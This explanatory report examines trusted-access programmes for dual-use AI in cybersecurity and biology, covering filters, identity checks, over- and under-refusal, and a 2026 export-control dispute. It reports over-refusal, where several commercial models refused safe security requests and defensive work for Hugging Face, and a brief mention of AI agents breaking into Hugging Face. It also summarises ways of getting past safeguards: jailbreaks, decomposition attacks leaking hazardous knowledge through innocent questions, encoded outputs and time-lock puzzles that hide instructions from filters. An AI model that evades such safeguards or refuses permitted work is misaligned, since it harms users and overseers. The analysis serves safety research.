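# Can powerful AI capabilities be offered to trusted users while being withheld from malicious ones?

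## What does it mean to give an AI capability to some people and not to others?

Under trusted access, an AI company gives vetted users a stronger or less restricted version of a model than it gives the public. Companies have offered it since early 2026, mainly for work in computer security and biology, where their models have dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that much of the knowledge behind vaccine manufacture overlaps with the knowledge behind biological weapons. Whether trusted access can work depends on separability, meaning how far a company can allow the beneficial uses of a capability without also allowing the harmful ones.

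OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's access programme, gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. The sender may want to repair the flaws before anyone else notices them, or the code may belong to someone else and the sender wants a way in. The wording of the request and the correct answer are the same in both cases.

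A developer whose new model is good at finding software flaws has to decide whether to release it to everybody, nobody, or some people. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how AI access could favour cyber defenders, recommends basing the decision on how dangerous the capability is. Modest capabilities would be openly released and actively promoted, riskier ones would have controlled distribution, and the riskiest would be "deny by default", with access for only a few selected defenders. At its strictest, this last policy limits the model to its developer and governments. Releasing a model to everybody gives attackers the tool on the same day as defenders. If nobody gets it, rivals may still build a similar model or a spy agency may steal one, and defenders then face a weapon they have never been able to practise against. The report calls this less obvious risk an "offensive overhang".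 In the report's own scenario, the developer of a flaw-finding model gives it first to vetted security researchers and the maintainers of widely used free software, so that they can make repairs before a broader release.

The decision need not be final. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at first let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

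A developer can offer a capability to some people and not to others because people can use a model without possessing it. A model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how it answers. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) observes that weights are therefore both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without seeing the file. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them the model itself. Trusted access adds access tiers, each with its own permitted capabilities and entry requirements. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download, run and retrain the weights.

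Shevlane thinks no release of practical know-how can tell people enough for the good uses but too little for the bad, because users either "know too little" to use the technology at all or know enough to use it as they like. Microsoft researchers faced this problem in 2019 with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no text from the model unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them unrestricted use of it.

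### Where a control can sit

A developer can put the control in the model, in the service around the model, or at the door.

A control in the model means that the capability is absent. The developer can leave material on a dangerous subject out of the training data (data filtering), or change the finished model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge (unlearning). The main advantage is that nobody can talk a model into revealing what it never learned. But the developer has to remove the dangerous skill, not merely hide it, while keeping related skills that are useful. Roland and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, can quickly restore what unlearning seemed to have removed. Removing virology from a model also takes it away from vaccine researchers, so a developer who wants to offer it to them and withhold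 it from others needs at least two models. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models for different users the gold standard of access control, but consider them too expensive at the scale of the largest systems.

A control in the service leaves the capability in the model and screens how people use it. The main tool is the safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests. Both the classifier and the model have to judge a user's purpose from what the user writes, which may be misleading. They also have to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful uses. Some companies use a fallback, which sends a blocked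 request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

A company can check who its customers are before giving them access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares this with the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that governments require of banks, which establish who a customer is and what they want the service for. It suggests that applicants for a dual-use model might show government identification and submit a statement of intended use, as scientists at many universities already do before they begin dual-use research. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires photo identification or business registration, and its higher tiers also require background checks and evidence of professional security work. Documents can establish only the first of the three things such a check has to get right: that applicants are who they claim to be, that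 their purpose is good and will stay good, and that nobody else later uses the account.

A developer may be unable to verify even simple facts about its users. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

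Publishing the weights removes the second and third kinds of control. The classifier is a separate program on the company's computers, so somebody who runs the model at home can leave it out. Checks on who may use the company's service serve no purpose once anyone can run the model elsewhere. A trained habit of refusing stays in the published model, but users can retrain the model to remove it. Only a capability missing from the model has some chance of staying unavailable, and only to people who lack the data or computing power to restore it. Shevlane stresses that a company can withdraw a feature from its own service the day it proves harmful, but can't recall a file that people have already copied. Theft of the weights would have the same effect, without a public announcement.

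Two models that Anthropic released in June 2026 illustrate the difference. Claude Fable 5 is for the public and Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) they have the same weights. They differ only in the safeguards around the model and in who can use it. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it, so Anthropic rates Fable's hacking ability as nearly identical to the older model's. This fallback provides a little of the security of a model that lacks the capability, but any request the classifiers miss is answered with the full capability of Mythos.

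### Two kinds of error

Each of these controls can fail by allowing a malicious use or by refusing a legitimate one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls these errors under-refusal and over-refusal. When a provider verifies users, it may accept an impostor with convincing papers or reject an honest researcher whose country issues no suitable certificate. When a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model, some of it may remain, and useful knowledge may be lost as well.

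Letting fewer malicious requests through tends to mean blocking more legitimate ones, and vice versa. A classifier might score each request by how harmful it looks and block everything above a threshold. The developer could avoid both errors only if every malicious request scored higher than every legitimate one. In dual-use fields the scores overlap, because penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, ask for much the same things as criminal hackers. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more of both. Anthropic deliberately sets its threshold low to miss fewer harmful requests, and it calls the band of probably harmless requests that get blocked as a result a safety margin.

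Anthropic has moved that line in both directions. After outside researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time. Anthropic later adjusted its biology safeguards so that far fewer harmless questions trigger them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) concedes that a safeguard strict enough to stop every malicious use of a model for hacking would also seriously damage defenders' work.

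Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives a million security requests, of which a thousand are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would let ten malicious requests through. It would also refuse 9,990 legitimate ones, about ten for every malicious request it stopped. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but this achieves little if the same person can open another. So even when a service is open to everyone, its filter depends partly on checks on who is opening an account.

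If there is a way out of the trade-off, it is better information. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might a malicious user, and the wording doesn't reveal which. The rest of the conversation helps little, since the user supplies that too. A hard-to-fake fact from outside the conversation, such as an institutional affiliation or a biosafety certificate, would help more. Wybitul argues that a company could then reduce over-refusals without reducing safety, by asking for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. An honest user who declines the check is no worse off.

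That argument is sound if the check is strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. If it isn't, the company has opened a route to answers that it used to withhold from everyone. Reducing under-refusals burdens users more, because they must now verify themselves to get answers that used to require no verification. For biology, Wybitul puts an upper bound on this inconvenience: if every question related to pathogens required verification, about 0.85% of queries would be affected. That figure is an average across users, though, and for a virologist the share would be closer to 100%.

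### Who the controls must stop

How good a control must be depends on who is trying to get past it. The easiest adversary to stop is an opportunist with an ordinary account, little skill and little patience. This person also has the most to gain from a capable model. *Asymmetry by Design* borrows a skill scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The scale runs from no skill through apprentice, practitioner and expert to a well-resourced state. A model near the top would lift a novice by several steps. But a refusal or a request for a passport is also most likely to put off the opportunist.

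A criminal group treats the same obstacles as expenses. It can pay someone to spend weeks on a jailbreak, or buy forged papers or another customer's login details, if the expected profit is larger. An imperfect control can still deter such a group if getting past it costs more than the crime would bring in, or more than another tool that would do the job.

States can do all of that and have further options. They can set up a company that looks real, steal the weights, or train their own model, and checks on customers don't affect the last two. States can still gain from access, though. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical and biological weapons. Vetted organisations also become targets, since an intruder in their network may find the stronger model already enabled. *Asymmetry by Design* would give the fullest access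 to major software suppliers because they are competent and well protected, but it notes that they are also prime targets for states.

The hardest case for an access check is a vetted user who later turns malicious, perhaps because of greed, a grievance or pressure from someone else. This person passed the check honestly, because it could only examine their past. The company then has to rely on what it can still see and limit inside the service, where the user's malicious requests closely resemble the ones it approved. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page of its programme for vetted security professionals, states that the company does not expect such checks to prevent all misuse and that they work in combination with other safeguards.

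Since the 1990s, governments have repeatedly asked technology companies for exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. One form is key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the decryption key. Exceptional access is a fair test for trusted access to AI because it also promised a powerful capability to trusted parties only. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) raises several objections to it, including two of the dangers just described, that outsiders could attack the keyholder and that an insider could abuse the key.

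## Can beneficial and dangerous uses be told apart?

Beneficial and dangerous uses of a capability can differ in the information they need, the steps they involve, or what the user wants the result for. If the information and steps are the same, the uses differ only in the user's intent.

If a dangerous use requires knowledge that beneficial uses don't, a developer can leave that knowledge out of the model. If the dangerous use involves a different task, a classifier can block it. If the uses differ only in the user's intent, the developer has to find out who the user is.

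### Cybersecurity

OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Defenders and attackers both need to know where a flaw is and what causes it, and their tasks are the same until the model finds the flaw. After that, the defender needs a repair, while the attacker needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in or do damage.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on three tasks for each of 430 software flaws: explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and writing an exploit. For one flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, the explanation describes a mistake in error handling, the proof of concept makes PHP crash, and the exploit gives an outsider remote control of a server. The researchers count all explanations as safe and all exploits as risky.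 Proofs of concept are harder to classify because they are used both for defensive testing and for developing exploits.

The researchers therefore rated each proof of concept on a four-level scale by how much work it leaves an attacker. A level-one proof only shows that someone can trigger the flaw, while a level-four proof achieves the attacker's goal or would after trivial changes. To check the scale, they asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. One of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, exploited 26 of 27 flaws when given a level-four proof, compared with 15 without it. With a level-three proof, it exploited 17 of 24, compared with 14 without it. The researchers drew the line between safe and risky just below level three, where they saw a sharp increase in the help to an attacker. So part of the danger can be judged from the task itself,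 without knowing the user's intent.

Experts still disagree about where particular requests fall. Three security specialists, with more than five years' experience on average, rated every proof of concept. Saebo and colleagues compared the ratings in pairs and found that the two experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time and the same side of the line 82.4% of the time. Two people guessing at random, in the proportions of the final labels, would choose the same side about 54% of the time, so the experts agreed well above chance. But in about one comparison in six they put the same request on opposite sides, and a classifier trained on such labels inherits the disagreement. The experts' task was also easier than a classifier's in one respect, because they judged how dangerous the product was and did not have to guess what anybody wanted it for.

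Purpose is harder to judge. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk, first separately and then by discussion. They had to discuss them because requests often don't say whether the user has permission or which system is the target. The final set has 50 requests of each kind, so it can't be used to estimate how common ambiguous requests are in practice. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), another collection of test prompts, has a benign version of each topic, a malicious one, and one that could plausibly serve either purpose. Four computer science students checked the labels. Students can recognise a malicious purpose when it is clear from the prompt, but real attackers have no reason to disclose theirs.

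Users can also state a good purpose, truthfully or not. Saebo and colleagues tested this on five models by adding a sentence to each request, for example that the user was doing a lab assignment or testing a client's security. Three models hardly changed their behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request and helped with fewer safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without an added sentence and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the sentence. A service can't act on what honest users say about their work without also helping users who lie.

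Most of the commercial models in the test did little to sort the middle group. Seven of the ten models were closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Five of these refused every proof of concept, including the 157 lower-risk ones, and refused 28–62% of all safe requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closest to matching a crude rule that allows every explanation and refuses everything else, but still scored slightly below it. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed some proofs of concept, but it refused the lower-risk ones more often (93%) than the higher-risk ones (76%). These results are better evidence of what companies have chosen to do than of what is possible, because 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the providers' filters rather than the models themselves.

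Anthropic has published the rules that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are meant to follow. They divide security work into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems, offer attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include breaking into systems and writing exploits, which professional testers do every day.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend towards defence.
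- Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws.

According to Anthropic, legitimate work in the high-risk group differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with what authorisation, neither of which is a property of the task.

The rules apply a different standard to finding flaws. Fable 5 may look for flaws that other widely available models could also find, but the classifiers should stop it from finding those that usually only top experts can. The danger of a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" therefore depends on which flaws the code contains, which nobody knows until the model has looked. It also depends on when the request is made. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it would have helped attackers greatly that month, when no other tool could, but it would not help them now because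 every scanner detects the flaw.

Even uses classed as benign can be hard to tell apart from dangerous ones. The rules list the reverse engineering of malware as benign, yet Anthropic warns security professionals on its help page that classifiers may interrupt their malware analysis unless they apply for verification. This overlap affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Saebo and colleagues report that leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight ones.

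### Biology

Vaccine research and weapons development can require some of the same knowledge and lab work. Anthropic points out that researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Drug research can overlap with weapons work too. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every request to isolate a toxin would have blocked that work.

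Anthropic's June 2026 launch post for Fable 5 describes a test involving a newer kind of overlap between beneficial and dangerous uses. Gene therapies often use adeno-associated viruses to deliver genes to a patient's cells. Developers change the virus's genes to improve it, but some changes prevent its outer shell from assembling. In the test, AI models had to predict how particular genetic changes would affect assembly. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished candidates, so the models could not recall the answers. Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outperformed specialised protein models without explicit training for the task.

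The test involves using knowledge of how genes shape a virus to predict what a genetic change will do. Both the knowledge and the predictions are useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic worries that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The evidence for that danger is indirect. The test covered shell assembly, the simplest trait to predict in this setting, in a therapeutic virus, and did not measure whether the skill carries over to harmful viruses.

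The result still matters for separability, because no list of forbidden facts would have covered this skill. Anthropic's classifiers used to block a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. The company is no longer sure this is enough, partly because well-resourced groups may want help with risky research and partly because models can now carry out real scientific tasks. Blocking a list of dangerous questions works less well when a model can reason its way to an answer from ordinary biology than when it mainly repeats what it has read.

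Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to let through everyday health questions, education and more clinical work, which cut the number of biology-related requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. The retrained classifier separates patients, students and doctors from research biologists, but doesn't distinguish among research biologists.

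### Where the overlap is greatest

The table compares activities within each domain, because the differences inside a domain are as large as those between domains.

| Domain | Activity | Can dangerous uses be marked off? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Mostly | Attackers gain far more than defenders, according to Anthropic |
| Cybersecurity | Proofs of concept | Partly, by how much work is left for an attacker | Pairs of experts agreed on the side of the line 82.4% of the time in the test by Saebo and colleagues |
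| Cybersecurity | Breaking into systems, writing exploits | Hardly: the overlap is nearly complete | Authorised testers imitate attackers on purpose |
| Biology | Everyday health questions, education | Yes, in most cases | Anthropic could allow many more of them while still blocking research biology |
| Biology | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Hardly: the overlap is nearly complete | Live vaccines, captopril and the virus-shell test |
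| Nuclear physics | Specialist research literature | Unclear | Roland and colleagues separated it from other subjects in training, but did not separate its good uses from its bad ones |

Only the row on proofs of concept is based on a measured rate of agreement between experts. The evidence for research biology consists of examples, mostly from a company explaining why its own filters are so broad. These examples show that some good and bad uses coincide, but not what share of research requests this affects.

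### What no filter can guarantee

Better training data and clearer rules would reduce a filter's mistakes. Three theoretical papers examine whether any filter could avoid mistakes entirely, and each finds an obstacle under certain assumptions.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge a text by its meaning instead of looking for forbidden words. If the text is a computer program, the filter may have to decide whether the program would do something forbidden. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no method can answer such questions correctly for every possible program. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit, but people still find it useful.

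The paper's second argument covers texts of limited length. A harmful text remains harmful when encoded if the reader can decode it. But a filter that sees only the output can't determine which codes the user can read, and under some code any harmless sentence could stand for a harmful one. A filter that accounted for every possible code would have to block everything or allow everything. This argument assumes that the model encodes text without mistakes. Its strict version doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the user's instructions, though Glukhov and colleagues expect such a filter to face the problem in the first argument again, since instructions can themselves be programs.

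Harmless answers can also add up to a harmful one, so a filter may judge every single answer correctly and still fail. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much forbidden knowledge leaks out in this way. They had small models question a larger one that had filters on both its inputs and its outputs. The forbidden knowledge consisted of answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. If *p* is the questioner's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and *p′* is its confidence afterwards, the leakage is

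*p′* × log(*p′*/*p*).

The first factor gives more weight to leaks that leave the questioner nearly certain. A rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold.

A series of innocent-looking questions extracted more information from the models than a well-known automated jailbreak and set off the filters less often. With one of the small models, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak. In one of the four comparisons, the difference could have been due to chance. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly also takes far less ability than making a weapon.

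The paper then works out what honest users would lose under a guarantee against such leakage. If the answers do not reinforce one another, a hundred answers leak at most a hundred times the limit for one. A company could enforce a limit by giving the real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. Suppose an answer could leak at most one unit, and the company will tolerate one unit over a hundred questions. It can then give a real answer only 1% of the time, so honest users lose 99% of the benefit on every question.

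That calculation treats every answer as if it could be the worst one. A more general bound in the same paper allows honest users to learn a lot, as long as they want to know different things from the malicious user. Honest users unavoidably lose out where both want the same knowledge, as they do in much of virology.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed, long computation to solve. A harmful instruction can be hidden in such a puzzle, which the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The proof assumes that secure puzzles of this kind exist, as cryptographers generally believe. A second result, on filters for a model's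 answers, covers filters with more computing power than the model, but only for a specially constructed kind of harm that is itself hard to recognise.

Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived. No company would deliberately build a model that unwraps hidden instructions and obeys them, and the theorem establishes only that such models can exist. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They also defend the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model, on the grounds that a company with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the model. That defence is less convincing for a company that trusts its own model and could have it check requests as well as answer them. A better reason to expect weak filters is that a company has to pay to run them on every request.

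These results show that the kinds of filter they describe cannot be guaranteed to stop every possible attack. They do not show how often a filter will stop a real attacker, and they leave several approaches open. A filter could examine the model's internal activity as it runs, which the proofs of Ball and colleagues do not cover. A company could restrict a model to approved questions and answers, if it can accept a much less useful product. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controlling access and monitoring users, arguing that people working in computer security have long had to manage problems they cannot solve completely.

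### When imperfect separation is enough

A company can tolerate many mistakes in judging ordinary requests if it can recognise the most harmful requests. Letting through a request to find an easily found flaw does little harm, because other tools would have found the flaw anyway. Anthropic made this argument about the bypass of Fable 5 that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026. The bypass exposed only flaws that weaker models could also find.

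The argument depends on whether the recognisable part of an attack is also the part that the attacker can't get elsewhere. In hacking, it may not be. Ransomware is easy to recognise, but a criminal may already have some and lack only a way into the victim's network. A flaw that nobody else knows about would provide one, and searching for such a flaw looks like any other security review. This is presumably why Anthropic tries to block the discovery of very difficult flaws, even though defenders would benefit from finding them. Even the prohibited group includes some techniques that defenders regularly practise, such as evading detection. Anthropic blocks them anyway because of the potential harm.

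Attacks that take many steps give an AI company more chances to notice them. If each of twenty steps had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker would complete them all unnoticed about 12% of the time. Anthropic keeps the traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that operate across many requests. But steps that look like ordinary work hardly raise the odds of detection. If only two of the twenty looked unusual, the attacker would escape notice 81% of the time. An attacker can also divide the steps among several accounts or companies, or use an open-weight model for some, and then no single company sees the whole sequence. In biology, many of the steps take place in a laboratory, where the AI company can't see them.

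Filters also have to act before the model produces something harmful. Saebo and colleagues found twelve cases in which filters stopped Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra only after the model had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. Newer models stopped much sooner. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate in 863 of 865 cases. But stopping sooner means deciding on less evidence, and watching a sequence of steps helps only if the company lets the sequence begin. Anthropic chose to block Fable 5 from break-ins and exploit writing at the outset, until it has better ways to limit such work to "known good actors".

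## Who gets stronger access today, and who decides?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run trusted-access programmes. They choose most of the participants themselves, but since June 2026 the US government has had a say in who may use some of the strongest models.

### From staged release to access tiers

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. Anyone could download each published version, so the delay gave OpenAI time to look for misuse but didn't give well-meaning members of the public earlier access than malicious ones. Structured access, which Shevlane proposed in 2022, makes it possible to give well-meaning users access first.

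*Asymmetry by Design* applied this idea to computer security in 2025 under the name differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier than likely attackers, or in a stronger form. One of its three policies, active promotion, is meant to help defenders who lack the money or staff to adopt new tools on their own. Another, controlled distribution, is meant to give a head start to the people who protect important systems.

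### What the companies offer

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals, and security teams could request an invitation to use more permissive models. OpenAI expected many developers to soon offer models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to have its own best models first.

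In April, OpenAI added tiers to its trusted access programme and announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), users at the basic level get the ordinary models with fewer interruptions. Users in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to check compiled programs for malware and flaws without the source code. OpenAI accepts that a more permissive model needs a more restricted release, so it first released this one to selected security vendors, organisations and researchers.

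OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 participants. Eight are banks or investment firms, and most of the rest are large technology or security companies. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a newer specialised model. Security professionals now apply through the page *Request Daybreak Access*.

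Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to its unreleased Mythos model so that they could prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). By early June the project included about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries (eWeek, *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*). Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which then offered a single level of access and covered only Anthropic's less powerful models.

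In October 2026 Anthropic divided that programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The safeguards permit different work in each tier. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals with a paid subscription can now apply for it with a photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

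Red Team Access also permits authorised break-ins and exploit writing. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply. An in-house red team must show that its employer has an established security programme, for example by holding a recognised certificate or having paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. The team also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report. Someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Existing Glasswing members moved into it without a new review. Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage are forbidden in every tier.

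Anthropic also sets rules for how approved users log in. Programs often log in with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Under Defense Access these keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys and require a login method that resists fake websites. Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key is useful. Anthropic also limits the number of users per organisation, to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. An organisation that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access everywhere until it is back within the limit.

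Participants normally have to let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse. But organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic storing any data, which leaves it with much less evidence if a vetted user later turns malicious.

By default, approved organisations may use the model only on their own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it wants to sell. Its staff can then use the model on a customer's systems and give the customer a finished report. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for defensive products whose users cannot instruct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. Without that restriction, one approved firm could open the model to thousands of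 people Anthropic had never checked.

Google has used both lasting restrictions and short delays. In July 2026 it reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and repairs software flaws, for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes that Google published neither selection criteria nor a date for general release. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to advanced models to "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* also names some of the company's cloud customers and security partners as recipients.

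Google gave trusted cyber defenders a 13-day head start on its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the defenders got access first when Google announced the model on 30 September, with paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers next in line. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

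The biology programmes are less developed. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a Life Science Research Special Access Program for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. These customers can get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but help with weapons stays blocked. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it planned to offer trusted access to academic and corporate biologists. Its Cyber Verification Program doesn't give them that access, because the biology safeguards stay in place in every tier.

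| Programme | What approved users get | Who can take part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber, basic level | Ordinary models with fewer interruptions | Individuals and teams that verify their identity | OpenAI, partly by automated checks |
| OpenAI, highest cyber tiers | Models fine-tuned for security work | Selected vendors, organisations and researchers | OpenAI |
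| Anthropic, Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of flaws | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, exploit writing | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Anthropic together with the US government |
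| Google, Fairwind Program | Early access to advanced models | Governments, some cloud customers, security partners | Google |
| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Detailed answers to dual-use biology questions | Vetted customers in biodefence and life sciences | OpenAI |

### How the US government came to share the decision

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that offered AI companies a way to involve the government before releasing a model. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other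 trusted partners get it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no power to require a licence for releasing a model.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by other means. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The letter followed the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

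The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, though Commerce applied the requirement to every foreign person.

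Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, because users receive answers and never see the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that users can train their own model on those answers, a technique called distillation, and so obtain part of the technology. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, and under the export rules that possibility doesn't make showing someone the program an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

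In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority more plausible. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack. That would justify stopping dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The legal case therefore depended partly on how well the filters worked.

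The two sides disagreed about that and about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. The company also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The government has not published evidence that would settle the question.

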